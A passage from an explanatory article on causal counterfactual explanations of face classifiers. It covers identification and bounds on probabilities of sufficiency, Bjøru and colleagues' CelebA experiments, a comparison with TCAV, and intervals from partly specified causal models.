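We divide people into groups by c. In each group, we find how often the people who actually have a′ get the prediction ŷ′. We then average these shares, weighting each group by how common it is among people with the old value a. To answer an interventional question about the whole population, we would use the same shares but weight each group by its size in that population.

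Shpitser and Pearl show that the formula is correct if the variables in c satisfy the back-door criterion. This requires that none of them is an effect of the concept that changes, and that together they block every path between the concept and the prediction that begins with an arrow into the concept. In most applications, this means that c has to account for all common causes of the concept and the prediction. The data must also include people with the concept's new value for every combination of values of c that occurs among people with the old value.

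The figures for gray hair in CelebA can serve as an illustration. The share with gray hair is 0.075 among old women and 0.226 among old men. Suppose that men make up 30% of the young people in some dataset and 60% of the old, that half of all the people are young, and that gender is the only variable that needs adjustment. There are then three different figures for gray hair in old age:

- among people who are actually old: 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.6 × 0.226 = 0.166
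- among everyone, if everyone were old: 0.55 × 0.075 + 0.45 × 0.226 = 0.143
- among people who are young, if they were old: 0.7 × 0.075 + 0.3 × 0.226 = 0.120

The first figure is too high for young people because it reflects the larger share of men among older people. The first example needed no such adjustment, and all three figures would have been 0.30.

No concept affects Young in the causal model for the age classifier, so c can be empty under the model's assumptions. The probability that young people would have been labelled old if they had been old is then the share of old people whom the classifier labels old. Age and gender are correlated in the photographs. Bjøru and colleagues regard this as an accident of how the data were selected and leave it out of the model, but a calculation made directly from the photographs would have to adjust for gender. With or without that adjustment,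 the calculation uses only real photographs and the classifier's predictions for them. It could also serve as a check on the generator and the noise distribution, since the classifier should label the generated old versions of all the young people "old" at about the calculated rate.

If a concept has only two values, there is a second way to get the answer, which works even when hidden common causes are present. It requires the interventional answer for the whole population, perhaps from an experiment. That answer is an average over the people who are already old and the people who are young:

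P(label "old" if everyone were old) = P(old) × P(label "old" | old) + P(young) × P(label "old" if they were old | young)

We can get every term except the last probability from ordinary data, so we can solve for it. With gray hair as the label, 0.143 = 0.5 × 0.166 + 0.5 × 0.120. If people could be young, middle-aged or old, we couldn't solve the equation because it would have two unknown probabilities, one for the young and one for the middle-aged.

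Ordinary data alone can sometimes give an answer despite hidden common causes. Suppose unmeasured motivation affects both who enrols in job training and how much people earn. If the training raises earnings only by way of a certificate, and motivation affects who gets the certificate only through enrolment, we can still calculate what those who enrolled would have earned without training. We combine the share of people with a certificate among those who did not enrol with the earnings of people with and without a certificate among those who did. Shpitser and Pearl give the exact condition for a single treatment. Ordinary data are enough unless a chain of hidden common causes connects the treatment with one of its own direct effects, counting only variables that can influence the outcome.

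The effect on the treated can also be harder to find than the effect on everyone. For some causal graphs, ordinary data determine what would happen if everybody got a certain dose of a drug, but not what would happen if the patients who now get another dose got that one instead. Their current dose is information about them, and conditioning on it can open a new path between the dose and the outcome.

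The same difficulty arises when the new value depends on the old one. "What if everyone were 60?" is interventional, but "What if everyone were ten years older?" depends on each person's present age, even though it has no context. The second question is therefore an exception to a simple reading of the rule, based only on the context. Shpitser and Pearl answer such questions by computing the effect separately for people of each present age and averaging the results. The difficulty matters less for a yes-or-no concept such as Young.

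### What changes when the prediction is in the context

Of the young people in the first example, 10% already have gray hair and the label "old", while 90% have the label "young". If all of them were old, 30% would get the label "old". That figure is an average over the two groups:

0.30 = 0.10 × s + 0.90 × p

Here s is the share of the gray-haired young people who would still have gray hair if they were old, and p is the answer for the people with the label "young". We have one equation and two unknowns. If ageing never removes gray hair, s is 1 and p is 0.20/0.90, or 0.222. If only 30% of the gray-haired young people would still have gray hair, s is 0.30 and p is 0.27/0.90, or 0.30.

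The two answers correspond to two noise distributions. As in the table for CelebA, the noise assigns each person a rule for gray hair.

| Rule for gray hair | Ageing never removes it | Hair when young and when old unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Only when old | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Always | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Only when young | 0 | 0.07 |

In both columns, "always" and "only when young" add up to 0.10, and "always" and "only when old" add up to 0.30, so both distributions fit the data perfectly. Others do too, and p can be anything from 0.222 to 0.333. More photographs would not narrow this range. Neither would an experiment that assigned people an age at random, because it would only produce the shares 0.10 and 0.30 again. We know exactly how this classifier works, so the uncertainty is only about people's hair.

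Shpitser and Pearl (2012) state the general result in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. If a cause acts directly on an outcome and the graph is all we know about the causal mechanisms, then even the results of every possible experiment are not enough to compute how often the actual outcome occurs together with a given outcome under another value of the cause. This is because an experiment cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time.

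In the example, knowing that someone is young does not cause this problem, because the noise that determines age is separate from the noise that determines hair colour, so age is no evidence about a person's rule for gray hair. Conditioning on the prediction does cause it, because this selects people by the noise that determines how they would respond. A young person with the label "young" cannot have the rule "always" or "only when young". This makes "only when old" more likely, by an amount that depends on how common each rule is overall.

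Shpitser and Pearl also give a procedure for deciding such cases. It draws the actual and hypothetical worlds as one graph with shared noise and merges any variables that must be the same in both. It then looks for a variable that has different values in the two worlds and feeds into variables connected by shared noise. If it finds none, it returns a formula in terms of experimental results; otherwise, no such formula exists. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) gives a similarly complete algorithm for any combination of observational and experimental data, which is closer to what researchers usually have.

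### Refused loans

Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the difference with the repayment period of a loan. In their causal graph, age and gender account for the common causes of the period an applicant chooses and the bank's decision. The question "How many applicants would get a loan if they all chose to repay it over 24 months?" is interventional, and one can answer it from past applications by adjusting for age and gender.

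We can also ask how probable approval would have been for the refused applicants if they had chosen 24 months. The repayment period affects the decision, so with a different period some of them might have been approved. This makes the question counterfactual, and the do-operator cannot express it. It is not quite a probability of sufficiency either, because some of the refused applicants may already have chosen 24 months.

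A third question, which Galhotra and colleagues do not ask in the example, falls between these two and concerns all the applicants who chose 48 months. It is also counterfactual, but we can answer it with the adjustment formula. We take the approval rate of 24-month applicants of each age and gender and weight it by the share of 48-month applicants who have that age and gender. The formula is no longer enough if we limit the question to the 48-month applicants whom the bank refused.

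### Assumptions that restore an answer

An extra assumption can make up for the missing information. Galhotra and colleagues use monotonicity, which means that a better value of an attribute never turns an approval into a refusal. In the example with gray hair, the corresponding assumption is that becoming old never changes the label from "old" to "young". This sets s to 1, and for two classes the equation becomes

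p = [P(prediction would be ŷ′ under do(a = a′) | a) − P(ŷ′ | a)] ÷ P(ŷ | a)

The first term is the effect on the treated, which the adjustment formula gives if its conditions hold. The other two are shares counted from the data. For young people labeled "young", the result is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.222, and the calculation does not require a noise distribution.

Monotonicity is plausible for a lender whose rules give more points for higher savings. It is less plausible for the effect of age on gray hair, since somebody who is gray at 30 might dye their hair at 60. For a neural network, it is a further assumption, because even if ageing never removed gray hair, the network could label some young faces old and their older versions young, unless its designers had ruled this out.

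Shpitser and Pearl also mention that data can determine the answer to every counterfactual question if all the relationships in a model are linear. The earlier example with income and savings shows why, since one can recover a person's noise by subtraction. But a classifier's prediction jumps from one class to another, so linearity can't hold for the label itself.

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that researchers must analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable and what assumptions the others need. This is a good reply for the figure of 0.30 among the young, which an experiment could confirm, but it does not make 0.222 testable. Dawid's objection still has some force for that second figure, and anyone who reports it should also report the assumption that ageing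 never removes gray hair.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. Pearl's approach allows a noise variable that assigns each person a complete rule, as in the tables for gray hair. Beckers argues that such a variable does not always correspond to anything real. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome and some chance remains, he treats what would happen under one value of a cause as independent of what would happen under another. In the example, this assumption gives the right-hand column of the table and an answer of 0.30.

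The proposal does not settle the example, however, because it applies only to models that include all the causes, and the example's model leaves out genes. Genes affect hair at every age, so being gray when young is some evidence that a person would also be gray when old. In a model that included genes, hair colour at the two ages might be independent among people with the same genes, but it would still be correlated across the population, so the answer would be below 0.30.

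The question about gray hair, whose answer was 0.318, is counterfactual by the rule because its context includes both the hair colour and the prediction. Unlike the question about age, though, it needs no noise distribution, because gray hair has no downstream concepts. The classifier can process the same photograph with and without gray hair, whereas a doctor can't make such a comparison with a single patient.

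## How is the subgroup probability estimated, and what did it show for face classifiers?

Bjøru and colleagues estimate the answer for a subgroup by asking the question about each of the subgroup's photographs in a dataset and averaging the answers. The figure of 0.318 for gray hair, for example, is an average over 1,505 photographs.

### From single photographs to a subgroup

The averaging follows from the law of total probability, which divides a probability into cases and weights each case by how common it is. Here each case is one possible input x, and the change do(a = a′) applies throughout:

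P(prediction would be ŷ′ | z_s, ŷ) = Σ over x of P(prediction would be ŷ′ | x, z_s, ŷ) × P(x | z_s, ŷ)

A photograph x determines its own concept values and prediction, so once we know x, the condition z_s adds no information. We can drop it from the first probability on the right, which leaves P(prediction would be ŷ′ | x, ŷ), the probability for a single photograph.

P(x | z_s, ŷ) is the share of the subgroup that consists of photograph x. Nobody knows this share for every photograph that could exist, so Bjøru and colleagues substitute the photographs they have. Let D* be the matched samples, meaning the photographs in the dataset that satisfy the subgroup's conditions, and let n be their number. Each matched sample gets a share of 1/n and every other photograph gets 0, which gives

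P(prediction would be ŷ′ | z_s, ŷ) ≈ (1/n) × Σ over x in D* of P(prediction would be ŷ′ | x, ŷ)

The first equation is exact, so the only new approximation is to let the matched samples represent the subgroup. Any error in the answers for single photographs carries over into the average. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the concept to change, its old and new values, the original and the new prediction, and any further conditions, such as gender.
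2. Run the classifier on every photograph in the dataset and keep the ones that meet the conditions.
3. For each of these matched samples, use the causal model to find how probable each combination of downstream concepts would be after the change.
4. Generate an image for each combination and classify it.
5. Add up the probabilities of the combinations whose images get the new prediction.
6. Average these sums over all the matched samples.

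For the question about age, the answers for three photographs are 1 for a man, 1 for a woman and 0.121 for another woman. If these were the only matched samples, the estimate would be (1 + 1 + 0.121)/3 = 0.707.

For a concept with no downstream concepts, each photograph needs only one generated image and its answer is 0 or 1, so the estimate becomes

(number of matched samples whose generated image gets the prediction ŷ′) ÷ n

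For gray hair, this means recolouring the hair in 1,505 photographs and counting how many of the new images the classifier labels old.

### The experiment with CelebA

Bjøru and colleagues trained a second classifier on CelebA to predict whether a person is attractive, another of the dataset's yes-or-no labels. Like the age classifier, it is a 50-layer ResNet, a type of neural network, with an accuracy above 80%. The matched samples come from a test set of 2,000 images.

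The vocabulary for the attractiveness classifier has nine concepts: Gender, Young, Makeup, Smiling, 5 o'Clock Shadow, Bushy Eyebrows, Arched Eyebrows, Big Nose and Pointy Nose. Bjøru and colleagues drew the causal graphs with a program that looks for pairs of concepts that depend on each other in the data. An expert, mainly a large language model, then decides which concept in each pair is the cause. Bjøru and colleagues departed from the data in two places, making Young independent of Gender and removing any direct link between Smiling and Big Nose.

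One of the resulting arrows runs from Gender to Smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues admit is debatable. If gender affects smiling indirectly, through what a society expects of women and men, they consider the arrow a fair simplification. But if the correlation comes from the way the photographs were selected, the arrow is wrong. Such mistakes have little effect on most of the results below, because they concern concepts with no downstream concepts. For these, the graph is used only to establish that no other concept needs to change.

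The generator is based on *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which uses a single network to make many kinds of change to an image. Earlier systems needed a separate network for every pair of image types, such as one to turn black hair blond and another to turn it brown. The generator takes a photograph and a list of the desired concept values, and returns an altered photograph. During training, other networks check whether the altered image shows the requested values. The generator is also trained to turn the altered image back into the original, which makes it less likely to change anything else. Bjøru and colleagues checked only by eye that the generator changes one concept at a time.

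The preprint and the journal version report the same probabilities but differ in a side comparison with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. For one man whom the classifier labels young, Grad-CAM highlights the chin in the preprint but the area around the eyes and one ear in the journal version. For copyright reasons, the journal version replaces the original photographs with copies that the generator made without changing the concept values. This probably explains the difference. If so, even a copy meant to match the original can change which parts of a face the classifier responds to.

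### From "young" to "old"

For the age classifier, Bjøru and colleagues changed one concept at a time in photographs that it labels young:

| Change | Probability of the label "old" |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Make the hair gray | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

Each row has its own subgroup. The row for makeup, for instance, covers only people who are wearing some.

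Because the average answer for the subgroup is 0.972, the woman whose answer was 0.121 must be a rare case. The average is 0.028 below 1, and each photograph with an answer of 0.121 or less is at least 0.879 below 1. Such photographs can therefore make up at most 0.028/0.879, or about 3%, of the subgroup.

Glasses almost never change the prediction on their own, but they can when combined with another change. In the images of that same woman, the classifier still predicted "young" when only her face was aged, but predicted "old" when glasses were added as well. The table covers only single changes, so a concept with a probability near 0 can still matter in combination with another.

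The low figure for glasses also suggests that redrawing a photograph is not enough to make a face look older to the classifier. If it were, adding glasses would have switched many predictions as well. But the gray-haired images are of poorer quality than the others, so image quality may still account for part of the result for gray hair.

Bjøru and colleagues conclude that hair colour is important for explaining the classifier's behaviour, and they suggest that a figure as high as 0.318 could prompt a check for bias before anyone uses the classifier. Gray hair is a real sign of age, so the figure alone is not evidence of bias. But many people in the subgroup really are young and would still be young with gray hair, so the new label would be wrong for them.

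The average combines two very different probabilities, 0.580 for men (301 of 519) and 0.181 for women (178 of 986). Gray hair is thus about three times as likely to change the prediction for a man as for a woman.

This comparison does not show that gender causes the difference, because Bjøru and colleagues conditioned on gender rather than changing it, so the two figures describe different people. The men in the subgroup may already look older than the women, in which case a smaller change would be enough to flip their label. More of the women probably wear makeup, which might offset the gray hair. The classifier may also have learned to associate gray hair with old men in particular, since 22.6% of old men in CelebA have gray hair but only 7.5% of old women do. One could separate these explanations by changing the gender of the same faces and then asking the question about gray hair again.

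### From "unattractive" to "attractive"

Bjøru and colleagues also asked which changes would make the second classifier label young people attractive when it currently labels them unattractive. Among those with a big nose, the probability that a smaller nose would be sufficient is 0.574 for women and 0.147 for men. Among those without a pointy nose, the probability that giving them one would be sufficient is 0.350 for women and 0.306 for men. For adding a smile, the probability is 0.242 for women and 0.181 for men.

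Bjøru and colleagues take these figures to mean that women would improve their chances most by getting rid of a big nose, and men by acquiring a pointy one. The figures do not establish this, because each describes a different group. The 0.574 applies only to women with big noses and the 0.350 only to women without pointy noses. For a woman who belongs to both groups, the two averages do not show which change would be more likely to work. Bjøru and colleagues also do not report how many photographs each group contains.

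Makeup is the only concept in this part of the experiment that affects other concepts in the causal graph, namely Pointy Nose and Arched Eyebrows. Makeup can affect the Pointy Nose label because the label describes how the nose looks in a photograph. For young women without makeup whom the classifier labels unattractive, adding makeup would be sufficient to change the label to attractive with a probability of 0.410. This probability falls to 0.353 if makeup leaves the nose and eyebrows unchanged.

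Adding a five o'clock shadow to women's faces makes the classifier label them attractive with a probability of 0.139, which is hard to believe. The classifier may have learned something odd about stubble, or the generator may change more than the stubble, and we can't tell which from the probability.

### TCAV scores for the same changes

Bjøru and colleagues compared these results with those of TCAV, which measures whether a tiny step towards a concept inside the network would raise the score for a class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), with examples such as whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

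The method starts with two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. It runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary, v, points from "without the concept" to "with the concept". For each image x to be tested, we calculate how fast the score for the class rises as the activations move along v:

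S(x) = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is greater than 0.

Kim and colleagues calculated this share over images of the class, such as photographs of zebras. Bjøru and colleagues instead used images that the classifier labels unattractive and that lack the new concept value, which makes the scores easier to compare with probabilities of sufficiency. The two measures still don't cover exactly the same group, because the TCAV scores include old people as well as young ones. To score the removal of a concept, Bjøru and colleagues reversed the direction v.

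The results for both methods are below. There is no figure for removing a five o'clock shadow from women.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.177 | 0.109 | 0.182 | 0.292 |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
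| Add a big nose | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.314 | 0.270 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Remove a pointy nose | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| Add a smile | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Remove a smile | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.408 | 0.443 |
| Add a five o'clock shadow | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.251 |
| Remove a five o'clock shadow | – | 0.000 | – | 0.788 |

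Both methods favour the same direction of change for noses and smiles, but opposite directions for eyebrows and stubble. They differ most on arched eyebrows. Adding them has by far the highest TCAV score for both women and men, but would hardly ever change the prediction.

The TCAV scores for adding and removing a concept always add up to roughly 1, because reversing v also reverses the sign of S(x). The scores for removal therefore contain little new information. The probabilities of sufficiency for adding and removing a concept aren't linked this way, and both could be 0.

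### Why the two methods disagree

Bjøru and colleagues give two reasons to expect these differences. One is that a probability of sufficiency measures how often a change to a photograph changes the prediction, while a TCAV score does not. The TCAV score of 0.995 and the probability of sufficiency of 0.034 for women could therefore both be correct, because arched eyebrows might raise the classifier's score slightly for almost every woman but change the label for very few.

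TCAV counts examples and does not measure the size of an effect. Bjøru and colleagues kept the count, but *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, replaces it with the raw value of S(x) before comparing that value with causal effects.

This reason cannot explain the whole table, however. A change can move the score for "attractive" above the threshold only by raising it. If a tiny step and the full change always moved the score in the same direction, the probability of sufficiency could never exceed the TCAV score for the same photographs. It is below the TCAV score everywhere in the table except for the removal of arched eyebrows, where the probabilities are 0.085 for women and 0.214 for men, but both TCAV scores are 0.011. The TCAV groups also include old people, but this could explain the gap among men only if less than about 5% of the men in the TCAV group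 were young.

The other reason Bjøru and colleagues give is that TCAV is more easily influenced by correlated concepts, and there is good evidence that this can happen. Kim and colleagues noted that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds that beards and neckties have similar directions in CelebA because both appear mostly in photographs of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) recounts that moving a generated face towards "necktie" can even add a moustache. A concept the network never uses can therefore get a high TCAV score because it is correlated with one it does use.

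Makeup is an obvious candidate for arched eyebrows, since it affects them in the causal graph. If women with arched eyebrows usually wear makeup, the direction for arched eyebrows may partly be a direction for makeup. The probability of sufficiency for makeup is 0.410 among young women without it, about twelve times the 0.034 for arched eyebrows. This difference is consistent with the explanation, but Bjøru and colleagues did not test it. They could have relearned the direction from photographs in which arched eyebrows and makeup are uncorrelated, and checked whether the score of 0.995 fell.

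A TCAV score can also be wrong when no other concept is correlated with the one being tested. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a widely used way of finding the direction v can produce arbitrary scores, even for a network that is insensitive to the concept and should score 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that directions found at different layers can have different effects, and Bjøru and colleagues used only one layer. Kim and colleagues recommend learning the direction many times, typically 500, and discarding scores that do not differ reliably from 0.5. Bjøru and colleagues report no such test. Even this test would not rule out the influence of makeup, because the scores would be consistent if every learned direction included makeup.

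The probabilities of sufficiency may be inaccurate instead. Bjøru and colleagues say that their figures for arched eyebrows reflect images in which only the eyebrows change, but the generator learned from the same photographs, which contain the same correlations. If it draws arched eyebrows too faintly, the probability for adding them will be too low. If it alters other features when it removes them, the 0.214 for men may mostly reflect those other changes.

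The experiment cannot show which method is right about arched eyebrows, because the attractiveness classifier's true sensitivity to each concept is unknown, as it is for most networks. Deciding between the methods would require a classifier whose sensitivities are already known. Kim and colleagues built such a case, with an approximate ground truth, and found that TCAV followed it closely. *Navigating Neural Space* used artificial pictures of birds for the same purpose.

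The same gap also weakens Bjøru and colleagues' claim that probabilities of sufficiency reflect differences between subgroups better than TCAV scores do. For removing a big nose, the probabilities are 0.574 for women and 0.147 for men, whereas the TCAV scores are 0.745 and 0.714. The larger difference between the probabilities is not necessarily more accurate. Both pairs of figures could be correct if a smaller nose raises the classifier's score for most women and most men, but the women's scores start closer to the threshold.

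## What can be said when the causal model is uncertain?

The figure of 0.410 for makeup depends partly on how many of the women would seem to have pointier noses or more arched eyebrows if they wore it. A photograph shows a woman either with makeup or without it, so Bjøru and colleagues had to infer this from a causal model. They chose one of many models that fit the photographs equally well, and across all these models the figure ranges from 0.401 to 0.442.

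### Why data and a graph are not enough

Take again the population in which 10% of young people and 30% of old people have gray hair, and a classifier labels people "old" exactly when their hair is gray. If t is the share of people who would be gray only when young, the two percentages determine the shares of the other three rules:

| Rule for gray hair | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.70 − t |
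| Only when old | 0.20 + t |
| Always | 0.10 − t |
| Only when young | t |

No share can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.10. For young people with the label "young", the probability that they would have been labelled old if they had been old is (0.20 + t)/0.90, which ranges from 0.222 to 0.333.

The range exists because there are four unknown shares but only three equations, one for each of the two percentages and one that makes the shares add up to 1. The gap between unknowns and equations grows with the number of causes. Gray Hair has two causes in the CelebA model, which gives 16 possible rules and five equations. Bjøru and colleagues set the probabilities of eleven rules to zero, which is exactly enough to leave a single solution. A concept with three yes-or-no causes has 256 possible rules and nine equations.

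Some of the eleven exclusions are easier to defend than others. Seven follow from the assumption that nobody loses gray hair by ageing. The other four concern how a person's hair as a woman relates to the same person's hair as a man. They don't affect questions about age, where gender stays fixed, but they do affect questions that change gender. Under the chosen rules, the probability that an old woman without gray hair would have had gray hair as a man is 0.151/0.925, or 0.163. Other rules that fit the same data give values up to 0.226/0.925, or 0.244. The lower figure depends on the assumption that anyone who would be gray as an old woman would also be gray as an old man, which has no obvious justification.

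### Bounds on the probability of sufficiency

One can also calculate the range directly, as Tian and Pearl did for any yes-or-no cause and effect in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000). They divide people into eight types, based on which value of the cause each person actually has and what outcome that person would have under each of its two values. Observations and experiments determine certain sums of the types' shares of the population. Linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a quantity under such constraints, then gives the bounds.

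As before, let a be the concept's old value, a′ its new value, ŷ the original prediction and ŷ′ the new one. The probability of sufficiency lies between

- lower bound: [P(ŷ′ under do(a′)) − P(ŷ′)] ÷ P(a, ŷ), or 0 if this is negative
- upper bound: [P(ŷ′ under do(a′)) − P(a′, ŷ′)] ÷ P(a, ŷ), or 1 if this is greater than 1

For example, in a group of 1,000 people, half of them young, 300 would have the label "old" if everyone were old. Of these 300, 150 are already old and already have the label, so the other 150 are currently young. Among the 500 young people, 50 have the label "old" and 450 have the label "young". If all 150 belong to the 450, the probability for that subgroup is 150/450 = 0.333. At the other extreme, the 150 include all 50 who already have the label "old", which leaves 100 from the 450 and a probability of 100/450 = 0.222.

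The bounds are sharp, meaning that some model consistent with the data reaches each end, so only further information could narrow the range. Tian and Pearl also show that both observational and experimental data are necessary in general. With only one kind, the probability of sufficiency could be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, observations are enough only because age and hair colour have no common cause.

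The same method gives bounds on the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause. If the cause makes the outcome more than twice as likely, and nothing else connects the two, this probability is greater than one half. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. In the example, being old makes the label "old" three times as likely, so at least two thirds of the old people who have the label would not have it if they were young.

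### What monotonicity adds

Monotonicity, here the assumption that becoming old never changes the label from "old" to "young", sets t to 0 and selects the answer 0.222.

Assuming monotonicity always gives the lower bound on the probability of sufficiency. Under this assumption, everyone who already has the new prediction would keep it after the change, so they make up as many as possible of the people who would then have it. That leaves the fewest from the subgroup. Wrongly assuming monotonicity can therefore understate the probability but cannot overstate it, provided that the rest of the calculation is right. A figure of 0.222 can be reported as "at least 0.222" even to a reader who doubts that gray hair is permanent.

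When there are no common causes and monotonicity holds, the formula reduces to one that epidemiologists call the "relative difference". The psychologist Cheng proposed the same formula as a measure of causal power, to explain how people judge the strength of causes. Tian and Pearl point out that such measures are probabilities of causation only under these two assumptions, which users of the measures rarely state.

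A test can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If ageing never removes the label "old", making everyone old must produce at least as many "old" labels as there are now. In the example, the share would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, which is consistent with monotonicity. But t affects neither figure, so the result would be the same for every value of t.

### Bounds and estimates in LEWIS

Galhotra and colleagues extended these bounds to subgroups and to attributes with more than two values. Their bounds on the sufficiency score in a context k are

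- lower bound: [P(a, ŷ | k) + P(a′, ŷ | k) − P(ŷ under do(a′) | k)] ÷ P(a, ŷ | k), or 0 if this is negative
- upper bound: [P(ŷ′ under do(a′) | k) − P(a′, ŷ′ | k)] ÷ P(a, ŷ | k), or 1 if this is greater than 1

For an attribute with two values, these are Tian and Pearl's bounds applied within the context. With more values, the lower bound can fall considerably. If 20% of the people in the example are middle-aged, 40% are young and 40% are old, the bounds are 0 and 0.50, because the middle-aged people could account for most of the new "old" labels.

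This range is wider than necessary if the adjustment formula applies. One can then calculate that 30% of the young people in particular would have the label "old" if they were old. The middle-aged people no longer affect the range, which is again 0.222 to 0.333. In *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, Shu, Wang and Li (2025) address the general problem of many values. They give explicit formulas for bounds that earlier work could express only recursively, and they relabel values to transfer a bound from one question to another.

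To get a single number instead of a range, LEWIS assumes monotonicity. With c for the variables that need adjustment, the sufficiency score is

[Σ over c of P(ŷ′ | a′, c, k) × P(c | a, k) − P(ŷ′ | a, k)] ÷ P(ŷ | a, k)

The context must not contain anything the change affects. In the example, if the context is the absence of gray hair, the formula gives 0, although the correct answer for young people without gray hair is 0.222 under monotonicity. The formula compares them with old people who also lack gray hair, so it leaves out the only way age affects the label.

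The restriction limits what LEWIS can estimate about an individual. When Galhotra and colleagues search for the easiest way to reverse a refusal, they condition only on attributes that the proposed change does not affect. The estimate for an applicant is therefore an average over people who share those attributes, and it ignores her current values for the downstream attributes. Bjøru and colleagues do use each photograph's downstream values, such as the absence of glasses, so they need a model of the noise.

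Galhotra and colleagues also tested what happens when monotonicity fails. They generated artificial loan data from equations in which age did not always affect the decision in the same direction, so they knew the true scores. To measure the violation, they took the approved people with the worse value and calculated the share whom the algorithm would refuse if they had the better one. When this share was below 0.25, the estimates differed from the true scores by less than 5%.

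That margin does not hold in general. If v is the size of the violation, the formula understates the answer by v × P(ŷ′ | a) ÷ P(ŷ | a). In the gray-hair example, a violation of 0.25 produces an error of 0.25 × 0.10/0.90, or about 0.03, because few young people have the label "old". If half of them had it, the error would be 0.25.

### Intervals from a partly specified model

Bjøru and colleagues also calculate ranges, but they do so from the causal model of the concepts. They start with a partly specified model, which has a graph and a list of possible rules for each concept but no fixed noise distribution. The calculation has three steps:

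1. For each concept, list every function from its direct causes to its value, as in the 16 rules for gray hair.
2. Keep every noise distribution that reproduces the shares observed in the data.
3. Find the lowest and highest answers that any combination of these distributions gives.

A model that allows every possible function is called canonical. Someone with relevant knowledge can rule out some of these functions, which may narrow the interval but can't widen it. Bjøru and colleagues find the interval's exact endpoints with a divide-and-conquer method from their earlier work. They also rely on work by Zaffalon and colleagues, who showed that a partly specified model corresponds to a credal network, which has a set of possible probability distributions instead of just one.

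The classifier h and the generator α stay the same throughout. For each photograph, h and α determine which combinations of downstream concepts lead to the new prediction, and the noise distribution only changes how much weight each combination gets. Bjøru and colleagues report three comparisons:

| Question | Fully specified model | Canonical interval | Concepts treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
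| One young woman: labelled old if she were old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.0 |
| All young people labelled young: labelled old if they were old? | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Young women without makeup labelled unattractive: labelled attractive with makeup? | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The first answer, 0.121, is the minimum of its interval rather than a central estimate. The woman has neither gray hair nor glasses, and either one would change her label, so the monotonicity assumption, which excludes rules by which people lose gray hair as they age, gives the lowest probability that she would acquire one of them.

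Most of the interval's width comes from the glasses. The bounds for gray hair are 0.074 and 0.075, so if hair and glasses respond to age independently, the reported interval implies that her probability of wearing glasses is between about 0.051 and 0.068.

The interventional stand-in, which ignores her present hair and glasses, is 0.137, almost at the upper bound. Ignoring them means assuming that whether a person has a feature when young is unrelated to whether they have it when old. Gray hair and glasses are both uncommon in these photographs, so under this assumption hardly anyone would have either one at both ages. This is close to the extreme case that gives the upper bound, in which nobody does. For a feature that most old people have, the stand-in would be near the lower bound. Bjøru and colleagues rightly warn that it is not always a reliable approximation.

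For young people as a whole, the choice of noise distribution hardly matters. The independent model ages each face without changing hair or glasses, and the classifier labels 96.6% of the resulting images old, so the downstream concepts can make a difference mainly for the remaining 3.4%. The chosen model's result is not at the bottom of the interval this time, probably because some of these people already wear glasses or have gray hair. Assuming that ageing never removes these features gives such people the highest probability of keeping them.

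For the makeup question, by contrast, treating the concepts as independent gives 0.353, which is well outside the interval. Every model with arrows from Makeup to Pointy Nose and Arched Eyebrows gives at least 0.401. Drawing those arrows therefore changes the answer by at least 0.048, which is more than the interval's width of 0.041.

These intervals are not confidence intervals. They do not account for errors in the generated images, the limited number of photographs, or mistakes in the graph. For example, the interval for making hair gray would have zero width because Gray Hair has no downstream concepts, even though the gray-haired images are the ones whose quality Bjøru and colleagues criticise.

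### Rare observations

An interval can also cover everything from 0 to 1, as it does for the probability that a gray-haired young woman in CelebA would still have gray hair if she were old. Only 0.1% of the young women in CelebA have gray hair, compared with 7.5% of the old women. That 7.5% could include all of the women who are gray when young or none of them. The model that Bjøru and colleagues chose gives a probability of exactly 1, while another model that fits equally well gives exactly 0.

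For young women without gray hair, by contrast, the range is 0.074 to 0.075. The uncertainty concerns the same 0.1% of women in both cases, but here it is spread over the other 99.9%. In general, such a range is no wider than the share of comparable people who lack the observed feature divided by the share who have it.

Bjøru and colleagues note that two models may give opposite explanations of a rare case, both with apparent certainty, even though rare cases are often the ones where an explanation matters most. They suggest using the middle of the interval when it is narrow. When it is wide, only more knowledge about the causes helps, such as knowing that gray hair seldom regains its colour.

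### Narrowing the range

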